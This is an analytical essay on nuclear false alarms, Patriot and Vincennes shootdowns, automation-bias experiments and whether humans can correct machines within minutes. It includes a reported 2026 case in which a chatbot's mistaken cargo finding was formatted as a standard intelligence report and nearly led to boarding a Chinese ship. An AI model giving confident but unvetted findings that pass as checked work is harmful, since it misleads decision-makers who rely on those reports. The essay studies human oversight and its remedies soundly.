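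The station was unfinished at the time. To save money, the Air Force had opened it with four scanning radars and no tracking radar, although one purpose of a tracking radar was to reduce false alarms. Ray records that work on the tracker began that month and ended in July 1961, and that the Air Force did not declare the station ready for automatic operation until January 1961. Engineers soon improved the filtering to keep the moon from setting off another alarm. The case shows that designers can overlook something as obvious as the moon, but it is weak evidence of how well a mature system works.

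### A test that looked like an attack, 1979

By 1979, NORAD was processing warning data on a set of computers called 427M. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. NORAD also tested software on these computers because it had nowhere else to do so.

On November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live warning displays. News reports said someone had loaded the wrong tape. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, calls this a distortion. Software that simulated an attack was running as a test and somehow got into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how this happened.

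The people who created the data had designed them to be convincing. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern as that of an all-out attack on command centers, bombers and missile silos, so officers could not have rejected it simply for looking odd.

In 1979, officers at SAC and the Pentagon's command center rejected a NORAD missile alarm because it conflicted with data from other equipment. Both places received some satellite and radar data directly, as well as through NORAD's computers. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the sequence to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at both places had noticed signs that could not have been present in a real mass attack. The NORAD display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but radars that were working normally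 had detected none. Officers concluded in less than six minutes that the alarm was false.

By then, NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without the president. Brown stressed that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated, and he was considerably reassured by how people had overridden the computer. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, was less reassured. He wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that officials were complacent about them.

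The most famous account of this alarm comes from Robert Gates, a former CIA director, who wrote in 1996 that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had told him about being woken at three in the morning. An aide, William Odom, reported 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Odom's notes, released in 2020, raise doubts about whether the call happened that night. Brzezinski may have combined this alarm with the next one, which would fit the figure of 2,200 better.

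### A faulty chip, 1980

NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In June 1980, a chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, according to Hart and Goldwater's Senate investigation (1980), *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

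In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, used declassified papers to reconstruct the night of June 3.

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
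| About 2:29 | SAC's display clears and the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a Missile Display Conference, the lowest level |
| 2:49 | The officer raises it to a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in senior commanders |
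| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:57 | The conference ends |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its own alert |

Borning wrote in 1987 that officers canceled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds, but this may describe only the first part of the incident, which lasted 33 minutes in Podvig's timeline. If submarines had launched real missiles at 2:25, the missiles would have landed well before the conference ended.

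Officers doubted the displays because the sensors showed nothing, and the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack and differed between command posts. Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. However, NORAD's staff could not see what their own equipment was sending to the other command posts. They could tell SAC that they had no sign of an attack, but they could not explain SAC's display.

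The senators concluded that the human part of the system had worked and that the country had not been close to nuclear war. They thought it was prudent to start the bombers' engines to protect the aircraft, since an attack would still have required many more steps. GAO (1985) later told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." Podvig thinks the incident shows how little a human in the loop guarantees. The officers had sensor data that contradicted the display, yet they followed their checklists and kept escalating the response. He adds that if an AI system had produced the display, a call to NORAD might not have helped, because NORAD might not have understood it either.

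I think the senators are right about how far the country was from war, and Podvig is right that people were slow to act on what they knew. Their behavior three days later supports him. NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, which recurred on June 6. SAC sent crews to their aircraft again, even though everyone knew by then that the system could generate false messages. This time, officers did not escalate to a Threat Assessment Conference, as the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reported that day. But SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert, 13 of them after the Pentagon's conference had ended.

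The faulty-chip explanation may also be incomplete. On May 28, an alternate command post had shown 9,000 missiles for a few seconds, which random 2s cannot explain. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

NORAD changed the test messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but now, under most conditions, had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before doing so. Hart and Goldwater also worried about missing a real attack. They asked whether officers busy tracing false data could have recognized one if an enemy had planted the false data beforehand.

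### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, 1983

The Soviet Union built the Oko satellite system to detect American missile launches. *Nuclear Near Miss* (Russia Matters, 2018) reports that Oko entered service in late 1982 although it was not fully ready. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the high political tension at the time, as the United States prepared to deploy new missiles in Europe.

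The system reported one American missile, then four more. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds registered on the satellites as rocket engines. Petrov had only minutes before ground radars would have picked up real missiles. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled knowing that "nobody would be able to correct my mistake". He dismissed the alarm, against his instructions, partly because he thought a real attack would be much larger. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the satellite system, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual.

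The evidence for the Petrov incident is weaker than for the American alarms. No comparable Soviet inquiry is public, and the story has circulated in the West only since the 1990s, mostly through Petrov's own recollections. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) takes the detail of the five missiles from a 1999 *Washington Post* report. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (PIR Center, Moscow, 2020) discusses whether the feat is fact or fiction.

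Even if Petrov remembered everything correctly, his decision may not have prevented a nuclear war. He could not launch missiles, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors would have had to decide how to respond. Soviet planners had also designed their forces mainly to survive an attack and retaliate afterward, so they had less reason than the Americans to act on a warning alone.

Petrov was also an unusual duty officer, because he was deputy head of the department responsible for the system's algorithms and spent most of his time adjusting its software. His decision is good evidence for having someone on duty who knows a machine's weaknesses, but most operators know their systems less well.

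### How likely an alarm is to be real

As in the earlier example of a satellite alarm during a tense week, the chance that an alarm is real depends partly on the prior probability of an attack, meaning how likely an attack was before the alarm.

Let a be the prior probability of an attack in a given hour, d the probability that the system detects a real attack, and f the probability that it raises a false alarm in an hour without one. An hour contains both an attack and an alarm with probability d × a, and a false alarm with probability f × (1 − a). The probability p that an alarm is real is therefore

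p = (d × a) / (d × a + f × (1 − a)).

Suppose, for illustration, that the system detects 99% of attacks and has a one-in-100,000 chance of raising a false alarm in any hour, or about one false alarm every eleven years.

| Chance of an attack in a given hour | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | about 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | about 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 91% |

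The machine is the same in every row, so its alarm always multiplies the odds of an attack by d/f, or 99,000. An officer who ignores the alarm is almost certainly right in the first row, but would probably be wrong in the last, where a crisis has made an attack a thousand times more likely.

Past incidents can help estimate f, the false-alarm rate. According to Hart and Goldwater, American command posts held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America from January 1979 to June 1980, about one every three or four days. Four incidents reached a Threat Assessment Conference. Simulated data caused one and a faulty chip another. The other two involved real objects, a rocket body falling out of orbit and a Soviet training launch with an unusual trajectory. If each of the four counts as a false alarm, f was about one in 3,300 per hour, about thirty times the rate in the table. At that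 rate, even under the assumptions in the table's crisis row, an alarm would have only about a 25% chance of being real.

Past records cannot supply the hourly chance of attack, a, in the same way. The American missile-warning radars have operated for about 66 years, or 580,000 hours, without a nuclear attack. By the rule of three, this shows with 95% confidence only that the average hourly chance was below about one in 190,000. With the illustrative sensors, an alarm in an average hour could have anything from a 0% to a 34% chance of being real. If about 30 days of that period were severe crises, the same method allows an hourly chance of attack during a crisis as high as one in 240, and an alarm then could have anything from a 0% to a more than 99% chance of being real. Past crises may also be a poor guide to the next one.

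Either a person during the alarm or a programmer years earlier therefore has to estimate the prior probability of an attack from the political situation. The reports they use can be wrong too. Borning describes four alarming reports that reached American commanders on the night of November 5, 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. The unidentified jets reported over Turkey were swans, the 100 Soviet fighters over Syria were escorting the country's president, the British bomber reportedly shot down had mechanical trouble, and the Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea was on a scheduled exercise. An officer who had raised the prior probability because of these reports would have been much more likely to believe a false radar warning an hour later.

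Borning expected officers in a crisis to be less likely to attribute a warning to computer error. The formula supports that reaction if an attack has become more likely. But a crisis can also make false alarms more common, for example because both sides move forces and test equipment. If the false-alarm rate in the last row rose tenfold, the probability that an alarm was real would fall from 91% to about 50%.

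### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

The US Army's Patriot system intercepts aircraft and missiles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews mostly encountered friendly aircraft. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties and Patriot batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

On March 23, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a fault on the aircraft. The battery was also short of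 communications equipment, so its crew had poor information about the surrounding air traffic. The crew had about a minute to decide. They believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen.

On April 2, Patriot operators also mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot. Between the two shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 had fired at a Patriot radar that seemed to be targeting his aircraft.

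People could have stopped both launches, but they had little independent evidence. The officers in 1979 and 1980 could compare the suspicious display with sensor data that reached them by another route, whereas the Tornado's identification system, which should have provided the check, gave no signal. The Defense Science Board found that identification systems had performed very poorly, as they had in earlier exercises. It also found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Those arrangements made sense for heavy missile attacks that would leave no time for discussion, but they were poorly suited to this war.

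Suppose, again for illustration, that the software caught all nine missiles but mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. Given the sortie figures above, it would raise 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so each alarm would have an 18% chance of being real. That is below the firing threshold of about 33% in the earlier example of an interceptor that might hit a friendly aircraft. Software that classified 99.9% of friendly flights correctly would therefore still have been too unreliable to fire on its classification alone. A heavier missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby could have justified firing with the same software.

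### A five-second pause, 2010

In a civilian example from financial markets, an automatic safeguard helped before anyone had worked out what was wrong. On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint investigation that September.

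US regulators found that on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price or time. High volume ordinarily suggests that there are plenty of buyers, but much of the volume that afternoon came from high-speed trading programs rapidly selling the same contracts to one another. The investor's program sold faster as volume rose, and buyers began to withdraw.

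At 2:45:28 p.m., a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds after calculating that the next trades could push the price beyond a set range. According to the regulators, the pressure to sell eased during the pause and more buyers appeared. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The timing suggests that the pause helped but does not prove it.

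It did not help everywhere. Trading in individual shares continued, and over the next several minutes some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later canceled many of those trades.

The safeguard worked without an accurate forecast or an understanding of the cause, because a five-second halt did little harm and traders could resume afterward. A warning system could similarly hold back a response automatically until a second sensor confirms the first. But if the attack is real, the missiles keep coming during the pause. How dangerous a pause is in a nuclear crisis depends on whether the country's forces can survive the wait, and submarines at sea probably can. A government also cannot make its enemy pause, as an exchange can when it stops everyone trading a contract at once.

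### What the record leaves out

The four nuclear alarms all ended safely, but four successes are very little evidence of a low failure rate. Even if these alarms were a fair sample, the earlier formula for a clean test record would rule out only failure rates above about 53%, at 95% confidence.

The nuclear false alarms that historians can study are not a fair sample. They include only alarms that did not lead to nuclear war, because such a war could have left nobody to study the failure. The Patriot shootings are on record as failures because many people survived to investigate them.

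Secrecy also distorts the sample. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages caused by its own computers and communications equipment, though its spokesmen guessed that there were two or three a year. The alarm of May 28, 1980, was not publicly known for decades, and the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* has since added other alarms to the public record. Less is known about the Soviet side. In 1987, four years after Petrov's alarm, Borning could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had ever failed like the American ones.

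None of the four alarms came during a war between the nuclear powers, when officers would have had good reason to expect an attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that American officers might have launched bombers if one of the false warnings had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis, according to the National Security Archive's summary of his work.

These cases also do not show how a machine would have performed without people. A program that launched whenever SAC's display showed an attack would have started a war in 1979 and again in 1980. A program that also required confirmation from the satellites and radars would have rejected both alarms. It might have done so faster than the officers, who took half an hour in June 1980 even though they had the right data. In 1983, a rule requiring ground radar to confirm the satellites' warning would have produced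 the same result as Petrov's judgment.

Such rules are easy to write once we know what went wrong. A designer in 1978 might have connected the program only to NORAD's central computers, because they combined the data from all the sensors. On November 9, 1979, those computers would have sent it false data showing a complete and convincing Soviet attack.

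## Whether a person can correct a machine within minutes

Officers rejected the false attack reports of 1979 and 1980 within minutes, but the Patriot crews of 2003 believed their computers and fired. Both groups were humans in the loop, so a person's presence does not guarantee that the machine will be corrected. To correct it, the person needs all four of the following: information from outside the machine, time to use that information, enough skill to judge it, and the freedom to refuse the machine's recommendation. A separate radar feed, for example, does not help an officer who has no time to read it.

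Witnesses made a similar point at a congressional human rights hearing in September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, according to Military Times. Most of the governments' promises of human control do not address whether a supervisor could step in in time.

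### When quick judgment deserves trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, describes when an expert's quick judgment is likely to be right. The two had expected to disagree, because Klein had mostly studied experts who judged well and Kahneman had mostly studied judgments that went wrong. Klein's examples included fire commanders, who had no time to compare options in a burning building. They usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it if they saw a problem. This worked because they had seen enough fires to recognize what was happening.

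Skilled intuition of this kind requires an environment regular enough to give reliable signs, and a person who has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. A building often gives signs that it is about to collapse, so an experienced commander's hunch about it is worth acting on. Long-term political forecasting lacks such a regular environment. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated experts forecast political events no better than untrained newspaper readers, and they attribute this to the subject rather than to the experts.

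A decision about nuclear retaliation meets neither condition. Nobody knows whether there are reliable signs that a government is about to launch, and a government planning a surprise attack would try to hide or fake them. Nobody has practiced the decision and seen the result. Exercises provide practice, but the feedback comes from whoever wrote them, which was Wiener's complaint about war games.

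People can also learn the wrong lesson from real experience. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true. Missile warning has a milder version of this problem. Every known warning of a nuclear missile attack has been false, so an officer who dismissed all of them would have a perfect record. That officer might feel able to recognize false alarms after learning only that they are common. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is correct.

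However, expertise is often uneven. Auditors may be good at checking accounts but poor at detecting fraud. Similarly, faulty displays are fairly common and investigators usually find the cause, so warning officers can become experts on these faults without becoming experts on an enemy's intentions.

The two conditions do not give machines an advantage here. Kahneman and Klein describe the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 studies, in which simple statistical formulas almost always predicted outcomes better than clinicians did. But researchers derived those formulas from data on past patients, and there is no comparable data on past nuclear wars.

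### When the rules run out

Supporters of human command reply that people can fall back on general knowledge in a situation no rule covers. The hearing in September opened with an example from Kirkuk, Iraq, where in 2004 an American squad leader named Nick Ellison met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding.

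A machine that had learned to treat gunfire as an attack might have fired. But Ellison's judgment fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions better than it first appears. People practice reading faces all their lives and soon find out when they are wrong, so he could rely on a familiar sign even though the situation was new. An officer looking at missile tracks can't see a face, but a call to the other country's leader might supply some of the missing signs, which is a good reason to leave time for one.

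General knowledge also lets people reason about whether a warning makes sense, as Petrov did when he doubted that a real attack would consist of only five missiles. Careful reasoning can go further beyond past cases than the fast intuition to which Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply, but it takes longer. Petrov's conclusion also depended on an assumption about how the United States would attack. General knowledge is no longer a purely human advantage, since the newest AI models can solve many unfamiliar puzzles.

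People may be more useful for noticing that something is wrong than for working out what to do. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognize an unfamiliar situation as a mark of real expertise. An officer who doesn't know what a strange radar pattern means may still realize that the software has never dealt with one like it. That is enough to justify holding fire, if doing so is safe.

### What people miss when a computer helps

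*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment on whether people notice a computer's mistakes. Eighty students did a simplified flying task in which they kept a marker on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed buttons as they passed points on a map. Half had a computerized aid that announced each event and told them how to respond. Skitka's team warned these students that the aid was sometimes wrong but that the gauges and the map never were.

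The students had to respond to 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction during another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none, even though accurate instruments were on the same screen.

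| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 94% | 82% |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 47% | 99% |
| All 100 | 89% | 84% |

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it gave the right instruction about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Telling people that a machine makes mistakes, or even convincing them of it, is evidently not enough to make them check it.

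Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) said that these results, from Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, should cause alarm about cockpit design. But students with the aid did better overall, because it was usually right. If it had failed on half the events and they had relied on it just as much, they would have got about 71% right, compared with 84% for students without it. Over a long session they would probably have noticed the failures and relied on it less, but a missile alert is too short for people to adjust in this way.

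The results also show how much the students improved on the machine. Let e be the share of cases that a machine gets wrong, c the share of those errors that a person corrects, and o the share of the machine's correct answers that the person ignores or spoils. The person makes the overall result more accurate when

e × c > (1 − e) × o.

The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so it would have scored 88 if it had been able to press the buttons itself. The students corrected about 5.6 of its 12 errors but mishandled about 5 events on which it was right, and scored 88.7. All their attention raised the score by less than one event in a hundred. Rearranging the formula gives

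e > o / (o + c),

which is about 11% here. If the machine had been wrong less often than that, the same students would have made the results worse.

This calculation weights all errors equally, but a mistaken launch may do far more harm than a late response. A person who can stop a launch but not start one may therefore be a valuable safeguard, even with mediocre judgment.

### Identifying aircraft in seconds

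Students pressing buttons are doing a very different task from officers judging a threat. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a more military task with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then recommended an answer, right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own.

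They changed their answer 23% of the time. Among those who received AI advice, the predicted chance of changing was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That is plausible, but these percentages combine right and wrong advice, and changing an answer is only a mistake if the advice is wrong.

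Participants who had done badly in practice were also more likely to change their answers after AI advice. This is sensible if the machine is good at the task. But in an unprecedented situation, a president may have good reason to doubt their own judgment and no reason to think the machine's is better.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had taken the same test in the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These figures understate the problem because the advice was right in many of those trials. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after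 adjustment for differences such as practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference. The cadets had studied AI and decision-making, but they also took the test three years later than the public, so the study cannot show which part of their background mattered.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrusting a good machine a far more common error than trusting a bad one. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44% of them, which gives about 519 trials if agreements are included, and the analysis has 516. If a cadet was right, received the same answer from the AI and kept it, the study may have counted this as rejecting the advice.

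### Advice under time pressure

Neither aircraft study can isolate the effect of time pressure, because the harder rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested time pressure separately. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by working through logical rules. Some saw an AI recommendation with an explanation before deciding, some answered first and then saw the recommendation, some had no help, and some had a mixture.

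In the larger of two experiments, some of the 316 participants worked under time pressure. They followed wrong advice more often when it came before their own decision than under the other arrangements, and they also answered faster. The researchers did not find this difference among the other participants. They suggest that people start from the recommendation and adjust away from it as they think, so those in a hurry stop adjusting too soon.

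In the other experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Once they had worked under time pressure, removing the timer changed their behavior little. If officers react the same way, giving them more time halfway through a crisis might not restore careful checking. But solving puzzles about aliens involves little fear, and the experiment lasted only 20 minutes.

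Some people relied on the AI much more than others, and their reliance in the first half of a session predicted their reliance in the second. In the larger experiment, the less reliant group did better with mixed forms of help than either people or the AI did alone. A military could use a similar test to choose warning officers, but voters do not use one to choose presidents.

None of these experiments used a language model. Their aids gave short instructions or simple explanations, whereas a language model can write a page of fluent argument for a wrong conclusion. This could give an officer more claims to check or make the officer feel that somebody has already checked them. The best-known recent case suggests that the second effect is a real danger, but the evidence comes from unnamed sources.

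### The airliner over the Persian Gulf, 1988

People can also make mistakes by rejecting correct information from a machine. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and, about seven minutes after takeoff, shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members had reported that it was descending toward them.

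The ship's equipment measured the aircraft's altitude correctly and picked up a code that civilian aircraft use, but the crew still had to decide what kind of aircraft it was. Kahn and colleagues probably overstate the case when they say that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

Lack of time was part of the problem, but the correct altitude was available throughout and took only seconds to read. The ship's displays made a mistake easier. The large screens that the commanders watched did not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a smaller display and report it aloud. A person who relays a machine's data to a decision-maker can add errors as well as remove them, and in this case the captain heard a false report of correct data, which nobody checked against the display before he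 fired.

Investigators could establish what the equipment recorded but not what each crew member saw, so the reason for the false reports is partly conjecture. One plausible explanation is that the crew reported what they expected, since the ship was already under attack. In a later flight-simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots tended to remember expected signals that had not been there. The Navy responded to the *Vincennes* disaster with a research program on decisions under stress, and Kahneman and Klein trace the growth of Klein's field to it.

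The Patriot crews accepted a false classification, while the crew of the *Vincennes* overlooked correct measurements. Telling operators to trust their equipment more would make the Patriot error more likely, and telling them to trust it less would make the *Vincennes* error more likely. In both cases the crew needed a quick way to check a claim against the measurements.

### The false report about a Chinese ship, 2026

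*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a more recent case. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The US military began preparing to intercept it.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives a fuller summary of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered the mistake.

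If this account is right, people did correct the machine, but they had far longer than a president would have during a missile attack. The analyst had time to write a report and others to plan a boarding, and the ship could not go far. Even so, the check came only shortly before the operation, and officials with only a few minutes to decide might never have reached it.

The report's format probably delayed the check. Decision-makers are used to treating a standard report as the work of a trained analyst who has weighed the sources. This one looked standard even though that work hadn't been done, so readers would have had little reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved. Circulating a report widely can also make its claim seem better supported than it is, because ten officers who have read the same report still have only one source.

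Press coverage of the incident has the same weakness. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) is an agency report on CNN's story, and Hindustan Times also summarized that story, so neither independently confirms it. CNN relied on four unnamed sources. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the original intelligence on the cargo came from, responded to CNN's questions.

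CNN also could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. It is unclear from the public accounts why officials decided to look again or whether the analyst's question contributed to the error. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted. If the incident happened as described, it is good evidence of how a chatbot's mistake could spread through a military, but not of how often this happens.

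### Freedom to refuse

Participants in the experiments faced no penalty for rejecting advice. An officer who refuses to act on a warning may be disobeying instructions, as Petrov was, and will have to answer for it if the attack is real. Even a president, whom nobody can overrule, may find it hard to resist advisers who have all seen the same machine's estimate. Kahn and colleagues warn that a military's own procedures could also require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies.

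The result of doing nothing may matter more than formal permission to refuse. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. A hesitant officer's reluctance to act therefore favors restraint when the machine needs approval (a human in the loop), but favors the machine's decision when it proceeds unless the officer intervenes (a human on the loop). To stop the machine in the second case, the officer must take the blame for intervening when they are least sure.

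Holding people accountable for their decisions is a doubtful remedy. Mosier and colleagues told some of the pilots in their study that they would be held accountable, but this did not significantly change the pilots' performance. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

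### Which remedies work

Some of the proposed remedies have experimental evidence behind them, though much of it is indirect.

| Remedy | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent instruments | Students with an unreliable aid | Followed about 65% of wrong instructions despite accurate gauges |
| A second person | Two-person crews compared with people working alone | No fewer errors |
| Training about automation bias | The same crew study | Followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many unannounced events |
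| Deciding before seeing the advice | Timed logic puzzles | Less overreliance than when advice came first |
| Saying whether advice came from an AI or a person | Cadets and the public | Little difference |
| Planted errors and automatic pauses | Not tested in these experiments | Unknown |

Independent sensors helped officers reject the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but the students in Skitka's study show that people may not check a second source even when they have one. A rule can require them to check, as the Strategic Air Command's did after June 1980. Software could go further by withholding a recommendation until data from a second sensor supported it. The rule would have to define a source by where its data came from, or two reports based on one chatbot's answer would satisfy it.

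Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews missed events the machine didn't announce and followed its wrong instructions as often as people working alone. When two people look at the same screen, its errors can mislead both of them. A second person would be a better safeguard with different data, or with orders to form a judgment before seeing the machine's.

Labels that identify machine output would have helped in the ship case, because readers would have known that a chatbot had produced the finding. But the word "AI" alone may change little. The cadets switched their answers in 6.5% of trials after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a human analyst, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They responded more to how thoroughly the adviser was described as having been tested, switching in 8.5% of trials when the description was of extensive testing and 4.6%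 when it was of testing still under way. A useful label would therefore list what the machine had been tested on and link each claim to its evidence. In an unprecedented situation, it should also include a warning that no relevant test exists.

Planting errors in training would give operators the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary. But operators would learn to catch the kinds of error that trainers had thought of, which are not the ones that matter most in an unprecedented situation. Trainers should use separate equipment, because errors planted in working systems could cause another false alarm like the one in 1979 and might lead operators to assume that any strange warning was a test.

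Records of real decisions could also help. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the September hearing that the Pentagon should review its operations to find out whether AI systems had identified the intended targets, according to Military Times. Such reviews would show how often operators catch mistakes in conventional targeting, which happens often enough to learn from, but not in nuclear retaliation.

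Of these remedies, only an automatic pause adds time, and it helps only if new information arrives before it ends. The five-second trading halt in 2010 let buyers return. A pause after a missile warning would have to last until ground radars could confirm or contradict the satellite data. The president starts to deliberate at about that point on Blair's timeline, so a ban on earlier launch orders would have little downside.

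An enemy that knew about the ban could try to blind the radars, so the rule would need to cover a loss of data. Continuing to hold fire is the safer default for a country whose submarines can retaliate later. Missiles fired from enemy submarines close to the coast could land before the pause ended, and the explosions would then confirm the attack.
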